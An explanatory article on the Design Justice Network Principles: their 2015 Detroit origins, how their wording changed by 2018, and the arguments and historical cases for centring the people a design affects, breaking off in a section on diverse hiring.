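# The Design Justice Network Principles: Centring the People Affected and Building on What Communities Already Do

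## Where the principles came from and the ideas behind them

The Design Justice Network Principles are ten commitments about who should lead design work and whom it should serve. About thirty people drafted the first version at a conference in Detroit in 2015, and the network that grew out of that meeting last revised the text in 2018. The principles are based on design justice, an approach concerned with how design distributes benefits and burdens, in which the people who bear the burdens should lead the work. The two most important commitments are to centre the people who live with the results of a design and to look for what already works in a community before making anything new. Designers, community organisers and researchers apply the principles to posters and city plans, and increasingly to software that scores or sorts people.

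### The Detroit workshop

Participants at the Allied Media Conference drafted the principles on 21 June 2015, in a session called "Generating Shared Principles for Design Justice". The conference brings together people who use media to push for social change, including filmmakers, radio producers, youth organisers, programmers, musicians and dancers. In *Design Justice* (2020), the best-known book on the subject, Sasha Costanza-Chock puts yearly attendance at over two thousand.

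Una Lee, a graphic designer, planned the session with Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore, and presented it with Wesley Taylor, a graphic designer and musician. Detroit groups such as the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition had already written their own principles, which the organisers could use as models. The main record of the day is the Design Justice Network's zine (a small self-published magazine) *Principles for Design Justice*, which lists thirty names, including those of the presenters. The participants described themselves as designers, artists, technologists, "all of the above, and none of the above".

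The principles began with small groups looking at three "design for change" stories that had recently come out of Detroit: the EMPWR coat, a winter coat for homeless people that turns into a sleeping bag; Shinola, a luxury watch company that advertised its employment of Detroiters; and Detroit Future City, a non-profit working on economic development. For each story, the groups listed the "characters" and placed them in a Venn diagram according to who took part in the design process, who benefited from the design, and who was harmed by it. The diagram could show people who were harmed by a design they had no say in, and people who both benefited and were harmed, which complicates any simple success story.

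Next the groups broke the design process into stages, from defining the problem through research, creative work, production and distribution to evaluation. Each group picked one stage and redesigned it by answering four further questions: who should participate, what motivates them, what they have to offer, and what methods could be used. After this, people completed two sentences, "Design justice is…" and "We do this by…", and their answers became the basis for the principles.

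The answers varied, and one proposed throwing giant dance parties. One participant wrote "Designing with instead of for", which still allows a professional designer to be in charge, while another wrote "Planning done by the community, for the community", which does not.

### The coat that helped and harmed

The group wrote a verdict in the zine on only one of the three stories, the coat. It granted that homeless Detroiters received a warm garment in the short term, but held that the coat "perpetuates poverty by posing as a solution, when it is really a distraction". The group did not explain further. Its reasoning was presumably that public attention and donors' money are limited, and that a clever coat attracts both while the lack of housing and income that puts people on the street stays as it was.

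That argument holds only if the coat draws effort away from something better, and the workshop offered no evidence that it does. Donors who pay for coats might otherwise have paid for housing, or for nothing at all. Either way, a person sleeping outside in a Michigan winter has good reason to want the coat.

The coat's designer, Veronika Scott, disputes part of the charge and concedes the rest. She began the project in 2010 as a student and, according to Hour Detroit's *Veronika Scott & Empowerment Plan*, spent three evenings a week at a shelter, researching and testing prototypes. She had experienced homelessness as a child. She told Detroitisit, in *Empowerment Plan Works to Empower a Community*, "I designed it with them, not just for them", referring to the shelter's residents. If so, the wearers belong in the "took part" circle, though this is Scott's account, not theirs.

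Scott sounds much like her critics on the larger point. She told Detroitisit that the coat on its own is "really a bandaid for a systemic issue", and that hiring people who need it makes a difference. She says the idea came from a woman at a shelter who shouted at her that people there needed jobs, not coats. Scott's non-profit, the Empowerment Plan, now recruits its sewing staff from Detroit shelters. According to its *our paid-to-learn model*, it pays them for a 40-hour week, of which about 60% goes to making coats and the rest to classes, counselling and other support. Most stay about two years.

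The Empowerment Plan provides many coats but few jobs. Its *EP FY23 24 Annual Report* lists 8,104 coats and 68 people employed in the year to March 2024. In 2026 the organisation delivered its 100,000th coat, to a resident of a Detroit shelter, as Model D reported in *100,000th Coat Delivered*. Demand still exceeds supply, with a waiting list of more than 4,000 coats according to 105.1 The Bounce's *How Empowerment Plan Employs People While Saving Lives* (2025).

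It is harder to say whether the jobs end homelessness for those who get them. The organisation reports on its website that 100% of former employees are in stable housing after a year, Hour Detroit was given a figure of 90%, and the board chair wrote in the annual report that nobody who went through the programme had ever become homeless again. None of these figures comes with a comparison group, and the hiring is selective. One employee recalled several rounds of interviews in which "you definitely have to prove your worth". People who get through that might have done better than average without the job.

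The workshop's verdict seems fair about the garment but incomplete about the organisation, because it leaves out that Scott had been hiring from shelters for about three years by then. The Empowerment Plan faces a harder question about who controls it. Under the 2015 text, design processes should end in "community ownership of the outcomes". Former participants now hold many of the support jobs, including in production, but the annual report shows only one programme graduate among the ten board members it lists.

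### The quarrel with good intentions

The workshop set out to define design justice in contrast to what the zine calls "design with good intentions". Lee (2016), in *2016 Network Gathering*, lists its more familiar names as social impact design, charitable design, and design for social good. Typically, a professional notices a problem in a community they do not belong to, devises a solution, and earns praise for trying.

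The group objected that a designer's good intentions don't show how a design affected people, and that a well-meaning process can still shut those people out. It did not accuse such designers of bad faith. Its most political objection was that charitable design can prop up the structures that create the need for it, which is a general version of the criticism of the coat. The group therefore wanted to replace the older view of the designer as a creative expert who supplies solutions with that of a "creative facilitator" who helps others work them out.

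When another thirty people met in Detroit in June 2016 to edit the draft, they also listed what might go wrong. According to Lee, they worried that the approach takes more time and money than ordinary design, that "collaboration is hard", and that powerful people with no interest in the substance would adopt the name. She wrote that they "did not have any easy solutions".

### The theory, and the book that supplied it

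The principles are written in plain language. Most of the academic vocabulary now used to discuss them comes from Costanza-Chock's book, which ties them to Black feminist thought. Costanza-Chock, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when writing the book, ran an activity at the 2016 gathering and later joined the network's steering committee, but was not one of the thirty people involved in 2015.

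"Design justice is not a term I created", Costanza-Chock writes, and the book's acknowledgments name all thirty people who wrote the first draft of the principles. The book offers its own definition of design justice as provisional and not as a replacement for the principles. An anonymous reviewer of the manuscript still saw a tension in a single author laying down how design ought to work while claiming to amplify what a movement already knew. Costanza-Chock accepts the point and promises to keep reminding the reader of it. The book's theory is therefore one member's account of why the principles are right, and a person could sign all ten while rejecting much of the theory.

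Design here covers far more than the work of professional designers. Costanza-Chock draws on the designer Victor Papanek, who called it "the conscious effort to impose a meaningful order" and thought that everybody does it. Yet only some people get paid and credited for designing. Specialist designers emerged with the Industrial Revolution, when factories needed people to plan goods for masses of strangers, and the direct contact between craftsman and user was lost. Under Papanek's broad definition, even the rules for granting visas are a design, with winners and losers. It is hard to say what the definition excludes, but the three workshop questions apply as well to a visa rule as to a coat.

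Intersectionality is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term, from 1989, for a kind of harm that people can miss when they look at one category at a time. Her best-known example is a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court saw no discrimination against women, because the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people, because it hired Black men to work on the line. Black women had no legal claim as a separate group. Even when courts in similar cases allowed statistics on Black women alone, there were usually too few Black women to prove a pattern. In design, likewise, a product can pass a check by sex and a check by race and still fail people who are disadvantaged on both counts.

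In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described race, class and gender as interlocking systems of oppression, which together she called the matrix of domination. The matrix can also include other systems. Nearly everyone experiences some mix of penalty and privilege, so people do not divide neatly into oppressors and oppressed. As a white US citizen with a university post, for example, Costanza-Chock had little fear of detention at an airport, but as a nonbinary trans person could expect the body scanner to raise an alarm. Collins also distinguished three levels at which people experience and resist oppression: personal life, the community and social institutions. In the design magazine AIGA Eye on Design, the network's organisers later gave "help dismantle the matrix of domination" as a purpose of their work.

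Standpoint theory holds that what people know depends on their position in society, and that those in disadvantaged positions can see things about power that others overlook. A manager knows a benefits office from its reports, while a claimant knows what happens when the form has no box for her situation. Collins added a qualification that enthusiasts sometimes omit, which is that every standpoint is partial and "no one group has a clear angle of vision". The theory therefore gives a reason to include the claimant in the discussion, but not by itself a reason to let her view settle every question.

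### The network today

The Design Justice Network is a sponsored project of Allied Media Projects, the Detroit non-profit that runs the conference. Signatories form the network's outer circle, and any individual or organisation can become one by signing the principles. Costanza-Chock's book put the number of signatories at over three hundred; the latest count, on Allied Media Projects' *Design Justice Network* page, is "over 2700". The count measures agreement with the principles and is little evidence of how many signatories work by them. Volunteers have translated the principles into seventeen languages.

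Signatories can also become members, of whom there are more than 500, according to the Design Justice Network's *Our Structure*. They can join a working group or start a "local node", a chapter in a particular place. A volunteer steering committee of five sets strategy and handles the budget. Its members are Taylor, Costanza-Chock, Nour Arafat, Boaz Sender and Elena Silvestrini. Lee, who instigated the principles, left the committee in 2021. Under the rules on the network's committee page, sitting members approve new ones by consensus, which is awkward for a body that wants communities to control the decisions that affect them.

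The Design Justice Network's *2024 End of Year Update To all Members & Signatories* (2024) announced a turn away from "an academic- and industry-focused network" and back to organising in particular places, along with a plan to pay people in key roles. In June 2025 the network's committee invited active local nodes to nominate delegates to join it and acknowledged "open conflict" in the network (Design Justice Network, 2025). Seven months later the same five people signed the winter update, which repeated the aim of moving beyond the committee and mentioned a "rupture" with former committee members and contractors without describing its cause (Design Justice Network, 2026). The network had about $103,000 in its accounts at the end of 2025 and had set aside grants of $5,000 for three local nodes to spend as they chose.

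## What the ten principles say and how their wording changed

Everyone who signs the principles agrees to the same 175 words and a short preamble. The Design Justice Network wrote the principles as promises ("We share", "We believe"), so they bind only the people who sign, and there is no penalty for breaking them. They respond to the preamble's complaint that the people design decisions hurt most "tend to have the least influence" on those decisions.

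Promises this broad are hard to picture in an ordinary job. At the launch of Costanza-Chock's book in April 2020, an audience member asked how to apply the principles at a car insurance company. Danny Spitzberg and Yindi Pei write in the Design Justice Network's *From the Desks of Designers and Researchers* (2022) that nobody had a satisfying answer. Eight people later developed a workshop about such cases. A designer at a car insurer might, for example, have to move accident claims from the telephone to an app.

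### What design is for

Under principle 1, signatories use design to "sustain, heal, and empower our communities" and to seek liberation from systems that exploit or oppress people. The insurer's designer would have to ask why the company wants the app. If the app gets money to people sooner after a crash, it probably passes. If managers want it because claimants give up on a form more readily than on a telephone call, it fails, and designing it well would do more harm than designing it badly.

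The Design Justice Network's 2017 zine, *Design Justice In Action*, advises designers to look into a company's values before agreeing to work for it, and to raise their concerns if they feel able to. It acknowledges that not everyone is in a position to do so. Taken literally, principle 1 would rule out most commercial work, because improving something like a claims form doesn't heal or free anyone. The network presumably doesn't take it that literally, since its members run workshops for people with company jobs.

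Principle 9 commits designers to "non-exploitative solutions" that reconnect people to the earth and to each other. It requires them to consider the people who make a product and those who live with its waste, as well as its users. Saba Sinha, a designer in Stockholm who grew up in India, describes in the Design Justice Network's 2022 zine how factory waste turned the river in her home city into a toxic sewage channel and local farmers lost their livelihoods. When her colleagues in Sweden discussed how to reduce waste, they praised clothes recycling, which did not address the river's pollution.

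For the claims app, the people out of sight might be the workers who label thousands of photographs of dented cars to train its software. Principle 9 rules out savings that depend on paying them badly. Its aim of reconnecting people to the earth is harder to apply to a claims app. The principle also applies to research. Anushka Jajodia, another contributor to the zine, suggests that a team state at the start how a study will benefit the participants and their community, the researcher, and the research itself. If the participants get nothing, she sees no point in calling the method non-extractive.

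### Whose voice and interests count

Principle 2 is to "center the voices" of directly affected people. For the claims app, these include the drivers who make claims, the cyclist one of them knocked over, and the call-centre staff whose work the app replaces. The designer has to find these people and put their views at the centre of the work, instead of relying on colleagues' guesses about a typical driver. The main argument for this is that affected people know things about the design that others miss, and have the most to lose from it.

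In the 2017 zine, Una Lee contrasts "good" design, in which designers have empathy with people, with "just" design, in which they must "listen to and believe" those most affected. But listening to people does not give them power over the decision. For example, an insurer could interview forty claimants, quote them, build what it had already planned, and still say it had centred their voices.

Principle 3 puts a design's impact on the community above the designer's intentions. In AIGA Eye on Design, the network's organisers gave the example of Giggle, a social media app for girls. Its makers wanted a space free from sexual harassment, so they used face scans to keep men out, but the software also shut out many trans women and girls. Under principle 3, the makers' good intentions do not excuse that result. Likewise, if the claims app shortens the average wait but people without smartphones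 wait longer, the insurer's designer can't defend it by saying the aim was to help everyone. Somebody has to check the results after the launch, when the designer may already be on another project.

The principles presumably also cover harm done during the design process. In the 2022 zine, design researcher M Strickland recalls choosing not to press an interviewee who was visibly upset after telling a traumatic story. Strickland's boss threatened to "make alternative arrangements" unless the interviews were done her way.

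According to principle 6, everyone is an expert "based on their own lived experience" and has something to contribute. A designer should therefore treat a claimant's account of filling in the form with a broken wrist as knowledge about the form, even before there are statistics to support it. The principle rules out dismissing people because they lack training. It does not make the claimant an expert on fraud detection or data security, though its loose wording could suggest that it does.

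### Process and the designer's role

Principle 4, which the network adapted from the principles of Allied Media Projects, describes change as emerging from an "accountable, accessible, and collaborative process" rather than arriving at the end of one. For the insurer, that means involving claimants before anyone decides to build an app, rather than asking them to comment on a finished product. It also means meeting at times and in languages that suit them, and telling them what happened to their suggestions.

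Principle 5 makes the designer a facilitator "rather than an expert". The network's 2016 exhibition zine, *Design Justice*, shows how a graphic designer from Studio Jaywall in Toronto handled this role. Over two months of weekly sessions, the designer helped about twenty residents, mostly aged 12 to 19, create the graphics for a sports court. When the residents showed their colour schemes, the designer asked how well the colours served the group's goals instead of passing judgement. But the designer later decided to be "more outspoken" about problems with the execution, so that the court would look good.

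Lee's studio, And Also Too, had more difficulty with a report on the justice system that it made with First Nations youth in Ontario. The young advisers had no clear favourite among the first ideas for the artwork and suggested combining some of them. The designers tried a turtle with a drum for a body, but the drawings became increasingly convoluted. Lee concluded that they had taken the advice too literally. She asked the artist, Nyle Johnston, to tell her where the drum came from, and the advisers immediately approved the five drawings that resulted. The project took 14 months instead of the planned four, mostly because the participants lived all over Ontario and the legal material was difficult.

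Both projects needed the designer's trained judgement, so principle 5 can't sensibly mean that this judgement has no value. Under principle 6, everyone is an expert, including the designer. Principle 5 rules out a designer deciding alone because of that training.

Principle 7 is to share "design knowledge and tools" with communities. In Toronto, the young people learned about construction and project management as well as drawing. A designer who follows the principle gives the community editable files and teaches people to use them, so they don't have to pay for help with every small change. The insurer's designer could give the research findings to a drivers' advice group, if the employment contract allows it.

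### Who controls the result, and where to begin

Principle 8 commits signatories to work towards "sustainable, community-led and -controlled outcomes". This is the hardest principle to follow at the insurance company, because shareholders own the app and a single designer can't give claimants control of it. An insurer owned by its policyholders would come closer. Short of that, the designer could press for a panel of claimants with power to block changes, since the principle rules out consulting people and then keeping every decision in-house. The designer would probably need colleagues to join in. The Design Justice Network's *Professionalized workplaces and design justice* (2020) reports that a workshop with 16 design students in San Francisco led to the realisation that employees need "power in numbers" to make management do the right thing.

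Principle 10 is to look for "what is already working at the community level" before seeking new solutions, and to honour traditional, indigenous and local knowledge. The main argument for it is that people with a problem have usually begun dealing with it already. For example, drivers who struggle with English may take their claim forms to a garage owner who knows how to fill them in, and the insurer might do more good by giving the owner a direct telephone line than by building an app. The principle rules out starting with the app and looking for a use for it afterwards. "Know when not to design" is one of the ten pieces of advice in the 2017 zine, and Costanza-Chock goes further in *Design Justice*, arguing that in many cases designers should refuse to design a system. The principles do not mention refusal. Principle 10 also leaves open what designers should do if they find nothing already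 working, or find something that works badly.

### The drafts of 2015, 2017 and 2018

The 2015 text was continuous, unnumbered prose, and the Design Justice Network published it in June 2016, according to its *Zines*. Lee writes that at a gathering that month, small groups edited one principle for ten minutes and then moved on to another, until each principle had been edited three times. The zine published in June 2017 contains ten numbered principles. Participants at the Allied Media Conference revised the principles that same month, so the zine probably shows the text they started from.

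In February 2018, the Design Justice Network's *Updates* (2018) announced that the principles were "now finalized". It thanked those who had helped to edit them but did not explain any of the changes, so the reasons suggested below are interpretation.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to centre | Voices "most marginalized" by racism, patriarchy and colonisation | Voices that are "most marginalized" | People who are "directly impacted" |
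| What outranks the designer | Impact outranks intentions | The community's insights outrank the designer's input | Impact outranks intentions |
| Existing practice | Adapt what works "in other contexts" and revive ancient approaches | Use it "in addition to" new solutions | Look for it before seeking new solutions |
| Who has the result | "Community ownership" | Community control, as a result of the process | Community control, as something to "work towards" |
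| Oppressive structures | "Dismantle" them | "Dismantle" them | "Seek liberation" from them |

The change to principle 2 affects who is included in the design process. Under the 2017 wording, the insurer's designer would have begun with the most marginalised claimants, perhaps disabled drivers or recent immigrants. Under the 2018 wording, a prosperous driver with a wrecked car also counts as directly affected, while a marginalised person whom the app doesn't affect is no longer included. A team can identify who is affected by a claims app more easily than it can agree on who is most oppressed, which may be why the network chose the new wording.

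The 2018 wording, however, loses the word "most", and with it the only guidance on whom to put first. The 2017 wording also covered "both design processes and outcomes", so marginalised people had to be at the centre of the results as well as the discussion. The older idea survives in part in the 2018 preamble, which promises to centre people who are "normally marginalized by design". A designer who wants to give priority to the worst-off can appeal to the preamble, but principle 2 doesn't require it.

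In 2017, principle 3 gave the community the final say when it disagreed with the designer. If residents wanted benches and the designer wanted planters, they would get benches. The 2018 version returns to the 2015 draft's idea of judging a design by its results. If residents insist on something that turns out to hurt them, the design satisfies the 2017 wording but not the 2018 one. If a designer ignores the residents but happens to produce something good for them, it satisfies only the 2018 wording. The network may have felt that principle 5 already covered the designer's authority, so principle 3 could cover results. But principle 3 now depends on somebody measuring the impact, and it does not specify who should.

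In principle 10, the 2018 text replaced the 2017 draft's "in addition to" with "before". A designer who could previously build the app and also support the garage owner now has to find out about the garage owner first, and may then see no need for the app. The 2018 text also dropped the political restriction to approaches that work "outside of colonialist and capitalist logic", so it covers a garage owner who fills in forms to bring in repair work, whom the 2017 draft would arguably have excluded. However, the 2015 draft encouraged designers to borrow from "other contexts", whereas the 2018 text directs them to the community itself, so a good solution from another city now has less support.

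Several smaller changes make the principles more modest. "Ownership" of the outcomes became control over them, and control became a goal rather than a promised result. Costanza-Chock, whose book prints the 2018 principles, still argues in it that communities should "materially own" both the design process and its results. "Dismantle" became "seek liberation", which a group can do by leaving a system or by destroying it. The new wording may be easier for someone with an ordinary job to sign honestly, but it also makes it harder to show that a signatory has failed.

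The claim about expertise became broader. In 2015, the principles described people as experts "in their own experiences", which limits their expertise to what they have lived through. By 2018, the principles described them as experts "based on" that experience and did not state a limit on the subject. The preamble also added "new technologies" to its list of things that design decisions shape.

### Who counts as the community, and what happens when it disagrees

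None of the principles defines "community", although the word appears in five of them. The 2018 version of principle 1 refers to "our communities", where the 2017 draft had "communities". The newer phrase suits an organiser working in her own neighbourhood, but it suits an insurer's designer much less well because the policyholders may have nothing in common except their insurer.

Jhono Bennett, an urban researcher in Johannesburg, warns in the 2022 zine that designers often use the word "community" romantically, to mean a united group of struggling people who all want the same thing. In South Africa, he argues, it usually means people who are not white. He blames this habit for some of the country's "white elephant" buildings, and recommends naming the specific group, such as the churchgoers or the football players. The Design Justice Network tells volunteer translators that the principles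 reflect a North American position.

Costanza-Chock leaves the question of what a community is, and how anyone can know what it wants, to "democratic theory and political philosophy". But the book does offer a rule for when affected people disagree. In a project about gentrification, designers might talk to landlords, developers, officials and wealthier newcomers during the research, but would then work under the leadership of organisations representing those most directly harmed. The rule is clear and restores the "most" that principle 2 lost. However, it is not part of the principles, and it fails when two groups both stand to lose a great deal. For example, long-standing tenants may oppose a new block of flats that families in overcrowded housing badly need. Who may speak for either group is also open to dispute.

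People can often talk until they agree when the matter is smaller. In Toronto, where no one stood to lose a home, the young people reached consensus on a design of multi-coloured figures around the centre of the court.

### When one principle conflicts with another

The text doesn't rank the principles, and their numbering doesn't show their importance. The network reordered the last three between 2017 and 2018, moving community control from tenth to eighth. The search for existing practice, which should come first in any project, moved from ninth to tenth.

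Suppose a farming village asks a designer for a cheap irrigation pump. The villagers lead the project, own the pumps and can repair them, which is everything principle 8 could require. But the pumps draw water faster than rain replaces it and will dry out the wetland beside the village within twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with principle 9.

In the network's 2016 exhibition zine, making a project sustainable meant ensuring that the community could continue the work after the designers left. The pumps meet that standard until the water runs out, so the word "sustainable" in principle 8 does not clearly rule them out, even though draining a wetland is not sustainable in the usual sense.

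A better approach is to ask who else the pumps affect. If people downstream fish in the wetland, they are also directly affected, and under principle 2 they should have a voice. The villagers might then settle for fewer pumps. Principle 10 could help too, if the village has an older custom of sharing water in dry years. But if nobody fishes there, and the villagers understand the loss and accept it because they need the harvest, the conflict remains and the designer has to choose.

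The designer could build the pumps, on the grounds that outsiders have overruled villages often enough. Or the designer could refuse, leaving the villagers free to buy pumps elsewhere. But if nobody else will supply them, refusal amounts to a veto, which is a strange power for a facilitator to have. Perhaps the most workable reading is that principle 8 settles who decides and principle 9 limits what a signatory will help with, though the text doesn't require that reading. The 2017 draft gave the wetland slightly more protection, because principle 1 then opposed structures that "exploit nature" and principle 6 affirmed the brilliance of all "living beings". By 2018, neither principle mentioned nature.

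### Whether a revision is under way

The network calls the principles a "living document" and dates their last update to summer 2018, a few months after it declared them final. It has not explained what changed in between.

In the 2022 zine, Spitzberg and Pei wrote that their working group might propose to "review, rewrite, and re-ratify" the principles every year or two. They saw this mainly as a way of learning by doing, since only a few people had ever helped write them. Nothing seems to have come of the idea, so most signatories have agreed to a text they had no part in designing. The Design Justice Network's June 2025 update invited readers to sign and share the existing text, and its January 2026 update proposed no changes. The latest item on its news page, *Participatory Design with La Maraña*, is an invitation to an online talk in August 2026.

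## The case for centring the people directly affected

Supporters of principle 2 give three reasons for it. Affected people know things about a design that outsiders are unlikely to learn. They have a moral claim to a say in what shapes their lives. And designers who don't answer to anyone affected will drift towards serving whoever pays them. Each argument has its own premises, so a person can accept one and reject the others. The arguments also support giving affected people different amounts of power. Someone convinced only that affected people have useful knowledge could stop at asking them good questions.

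### What outsiders are unlikely to find out

The first premise of the argument from knowledge is that a design's success depends on the details of people's daily circumstances. The people in those circumstances know the details but can't easily pass them on, and designers' usual substitutes for involving them work badly. If all of this is true, a team that leaves affected people out will make avoidable mistakes.

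In the 1960s, planners in Denver were working on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. They saw that local shopkeepers overcharged residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) reports the residents' reply that the shops also gave credit and advice, and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare or salary cheque. The planners had known about the high prices but learned about these services from the residents. They dropped the planned classes and agreed to help set up credit institutions instead.

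Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has an economic explanation for why such knowledge doesn't reach designers. Explaining an unusual need to a manufacturer takes time and effort, so users often find it easier to modify the product themselves. In *Design Practices*, the second chapter of *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock adds that explaining takes more effort the greater the social distance between user and designer. For example, a designer who has never cashed a welfare cheque needs more explained than one who has.

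Designers often try to imagine the people they are designing for, and many teams write personas, which are short fictional profiles of users. Costanza-Chock grants that personas can help a team remember whom it is designing for, but found no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory products, and none comparing invented personas with having diverse users on the team. This part of the argument therefore rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

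The evidence is stronger against disability simulation, in which a person who can walk spends time in a wheelchair to learn what wheelchair users experience. According to Costanza-Chock, a meta-analysis has discredited the exercise. Participants lack a wheelchair user's skills, so they overestimate how much the disability limits people. They also tend to think of devices to help people walk, while disabled people may be more interested in making buildings more accessible.

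Costanza-Chock goes too far in writing that community members' knowledge is "sure to produce" ideas that outsiders would miss. Sometimes it won't, and whether lived experience amounts to expertise is a separate dispute. The way designers ask also matters. Surveys in the 1960s repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein points out that most of them answered without knowing the other options. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower, so people need to join early enough to learn what the options are.

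### A claim to a say

The moral argument would hold even if designers already knew everything. It rests on the premises that people are entitled to direct their own lives and that they lose some of that control when others make major decisions about their lives without them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the basic intuition as wanting "a say in decisions that significantly affect my life".

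Centring the people affected is a specific case of what philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes how other theorists extend it to companies, charities and individuals. Design justice needs that extension because companies make many of the decisions it is concerned with.

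Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, reaches the principle by asking how a democracy can choose its first electorate. It can't do so by vote, because that vote would need an electorate too, so some other principle has to come first. If any electorate would do, white-ruled Rhodesia would count as a democracy. The usual answer is that people who share a territory or a history should govern themselves together. Goodin replies that this makes sense only because neighbours' actions usually affect one another's interests, which makes territory just a rough guide to shared interests.

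Another option is to include only the people a rule binds. But a government's fishing quota binds its own fishermen and also affects foreign ones. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating this narrower principle as part of the broader one. For the car insurer's claims app, the narrower principle would cover the policyholder but probably not the cyclist the policyholder knocked over.

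Goodin finds it harder to say who is affected, because that depends on what gets decided. The call-centre staff may lose their jobs if the insurer replaces its telephone line with an app, but if it keeps the line, they lose nothing and so, by that test, had no claim to take part. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, which covers the staff whatever the insurer decides. But almost anything could be on the agenda, so almost everyone in the world would have a claim to vote on almost everything. Goodin accepts this as the ideal but admits that it can't be done. As a second best, he suggests international law under which people could be compensated for the effects of other people's decisions.

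Principle 2 avoids this result by covering only people who are "directly" impacted, a word it doesn't define. But centring people presumably means giving them more than an equal say, which Goodin's argument doesn't justify. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss one rule that would do this by weighting each person's vote according to how much the decision affects her compared with others. In a dispute over redevelopment, tenants facing eviction would outweigh a passer-by, but a landlord with a fortune at stake might outweigh the tenants. Dahl had a similar worry about people who pay more tax.

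Supporters of design justice therefore have to hold that some interests matter more than others. According to Fung and Gray, Warren takes this view and gives special importance to self-development and self-determination. Losing a home threatens both of these more than losing rental income usually does.

Some critics think that basic rights explain these cases better. If a computer wrongly refuses a woman a benefit, she can complain that she was entitled to the money, whether or not anyone consulted her about the software. That seems right for clear entitlements, but it doesn't cover many design decisions, since nobody has a basic right to a particular layout for a park or a form. A say can be a vote, but Fung and Gray also count a right to speak, or a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. The moral argument supports giving affected people some influence, but it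 doesn't settle how much.

### Who the designer answers to

The argument about accountability applies even to well-meaning designers. Every design trades one group's convenience against another's, and designers depend on the people who pay for the work and can end it. Those people are seldom the ones a bad design hurts most. Over many small decisions, the work will tend to favour those who pay unless the people affected also have some power over it.

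Ordinary business pressures are enough to cause this. Von Hippel found that economies of scale push firms to sell existing products to everyone, including people they suit poorly. Costanza-Chock notes that groups that are small or have little money lose the most. A firm can make this worse by studying only its current users. It improves the product for them, other people stay away, and the next round of research misses them again.

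Complaints from users may lead to only a partial fix. In 2016 the dating app Tinder responded to pressure by letting people display genders other than man and woman. According to Costanza-Chock, its search and matching still used only those two.

*#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018) quotes a respondent who had asked community organisations what they needed from an online directory. The organisations didn't need one, "but the funders really wanted to" go ahead. More research wouldn't have helped, because the team already knew the answer.

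This argument is strongest for tenants, benefit claimants and employees, who often can't leave. It is weaker where people can easily go elsewhere, since a dating app, for example, will lose users if it annoys them.

### What earlier movements won

Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where trade unionists worked with software developers such as Kristen Nygaard. They worried that employers would use new technology to cut jobs and make the remaining ones less skilled. From the 1960s, the Norwegian Industrial Democracy Project brought choices about technology into collective bargaining. In the later UTOPIA project, researchers and the Nordic Graphic Workers Union worked with newspaper typographers to develop page-layout software. Costanza-Chock, following the philosopher Peter Asaro, describes UTOPIA as the first well-known success after earlier experiments had failed.

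The workers won a useful tool and, more importantly, a chance to negotiate over technology. They had a union's backing, which many later participants in design workshops lacked. Costanza-Chock writes that participatory design in the United States has, at worst, become a way to collect product ideas.

In participatory action research, the people whom a study concerns help to choose its questions, collect the data and draw the conclusions. They gain some control over how others describe their problem, though this is less tangible than a law or a contract. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) uses the sociologist John Gaventa's distinction between finding a sympathetic expert to speak for a movement, which Gaventa calls the "hired gun" approach, and having the movement's members take part in producing the knowledge.

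Disability activists popularised the slogan "nothing about us without us" in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that people are disabled largely by buildings and institutions, so someone who can't climb a flight of steps needs a ramp rather than a cure. Their protests, lawsuits and lobbying helped win the Americans with Disabilities Act and accessibility standards for buildings, broadcasting and websites.

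Costanza-Chock calls these victories partial but concludes from them that institutions can make accountability formal. Once a standard requires a ramp, an architect has to provide one even if nobody on the project uses a wheelchair. This protects disabled people without requiring them to attend every meeting, though the standard may not cover needs that its writers didn't foresee.

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, helped change how American researchers tested HIV drugs. In the 1980s, researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded patients who were taking or had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, an activist, wanted to join a trial of a drug he thought might keep him from going blind, but the trial's rules excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Sutton said that his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better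 trial.

Activists knew what such rules did in practice. Some patients lied to get into trials, others secretly broke the rules once they were in, and some trials couldn't recruit enough people. The rules were meant to keep the data clean, but they were making it worse. The argument from knowledge is most convincing here because what the patients knew was relevant to the researchers' own goal.

This knowledge alone did not get the activists a hearing. More than a thousand people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988, and again at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990. Activists also taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP's members. They found allies among doctors and statisticians who already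 thought trials should resemble ordinary medical practice. Their greatest advantage was that trials needed willing volunteers, and researchers had come to believe the activists spoke for those volunteers.

According to Epstein, activists won support for broader entry rules, more varied groups of patients, and permission to take other medicines during a trial. They gained votes on the NIH committees that oversee AIDS drug development and places at FDA advisory meetings. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book published in Issues in Science and Technology, says the conflicts over drug trials "fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates".

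The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and some later favoured stricter trials themselves. Their success is good evidence that affected people can improve expert work, but weaker evidence that groups with less money, education and free time could do the same.

### From diverse hiring to community control

Technology companies often respond to complaints about exclusion by promising to hire more diverse staff. *Design Practices* reports that women hold only 26% of US technology jobs, and Black women only 3% of programming jobs. It also cites a McKinsey study of 366 firms that linked racially diverse senior management to higher profits, although this doesn't prove that diversity caused the profits.

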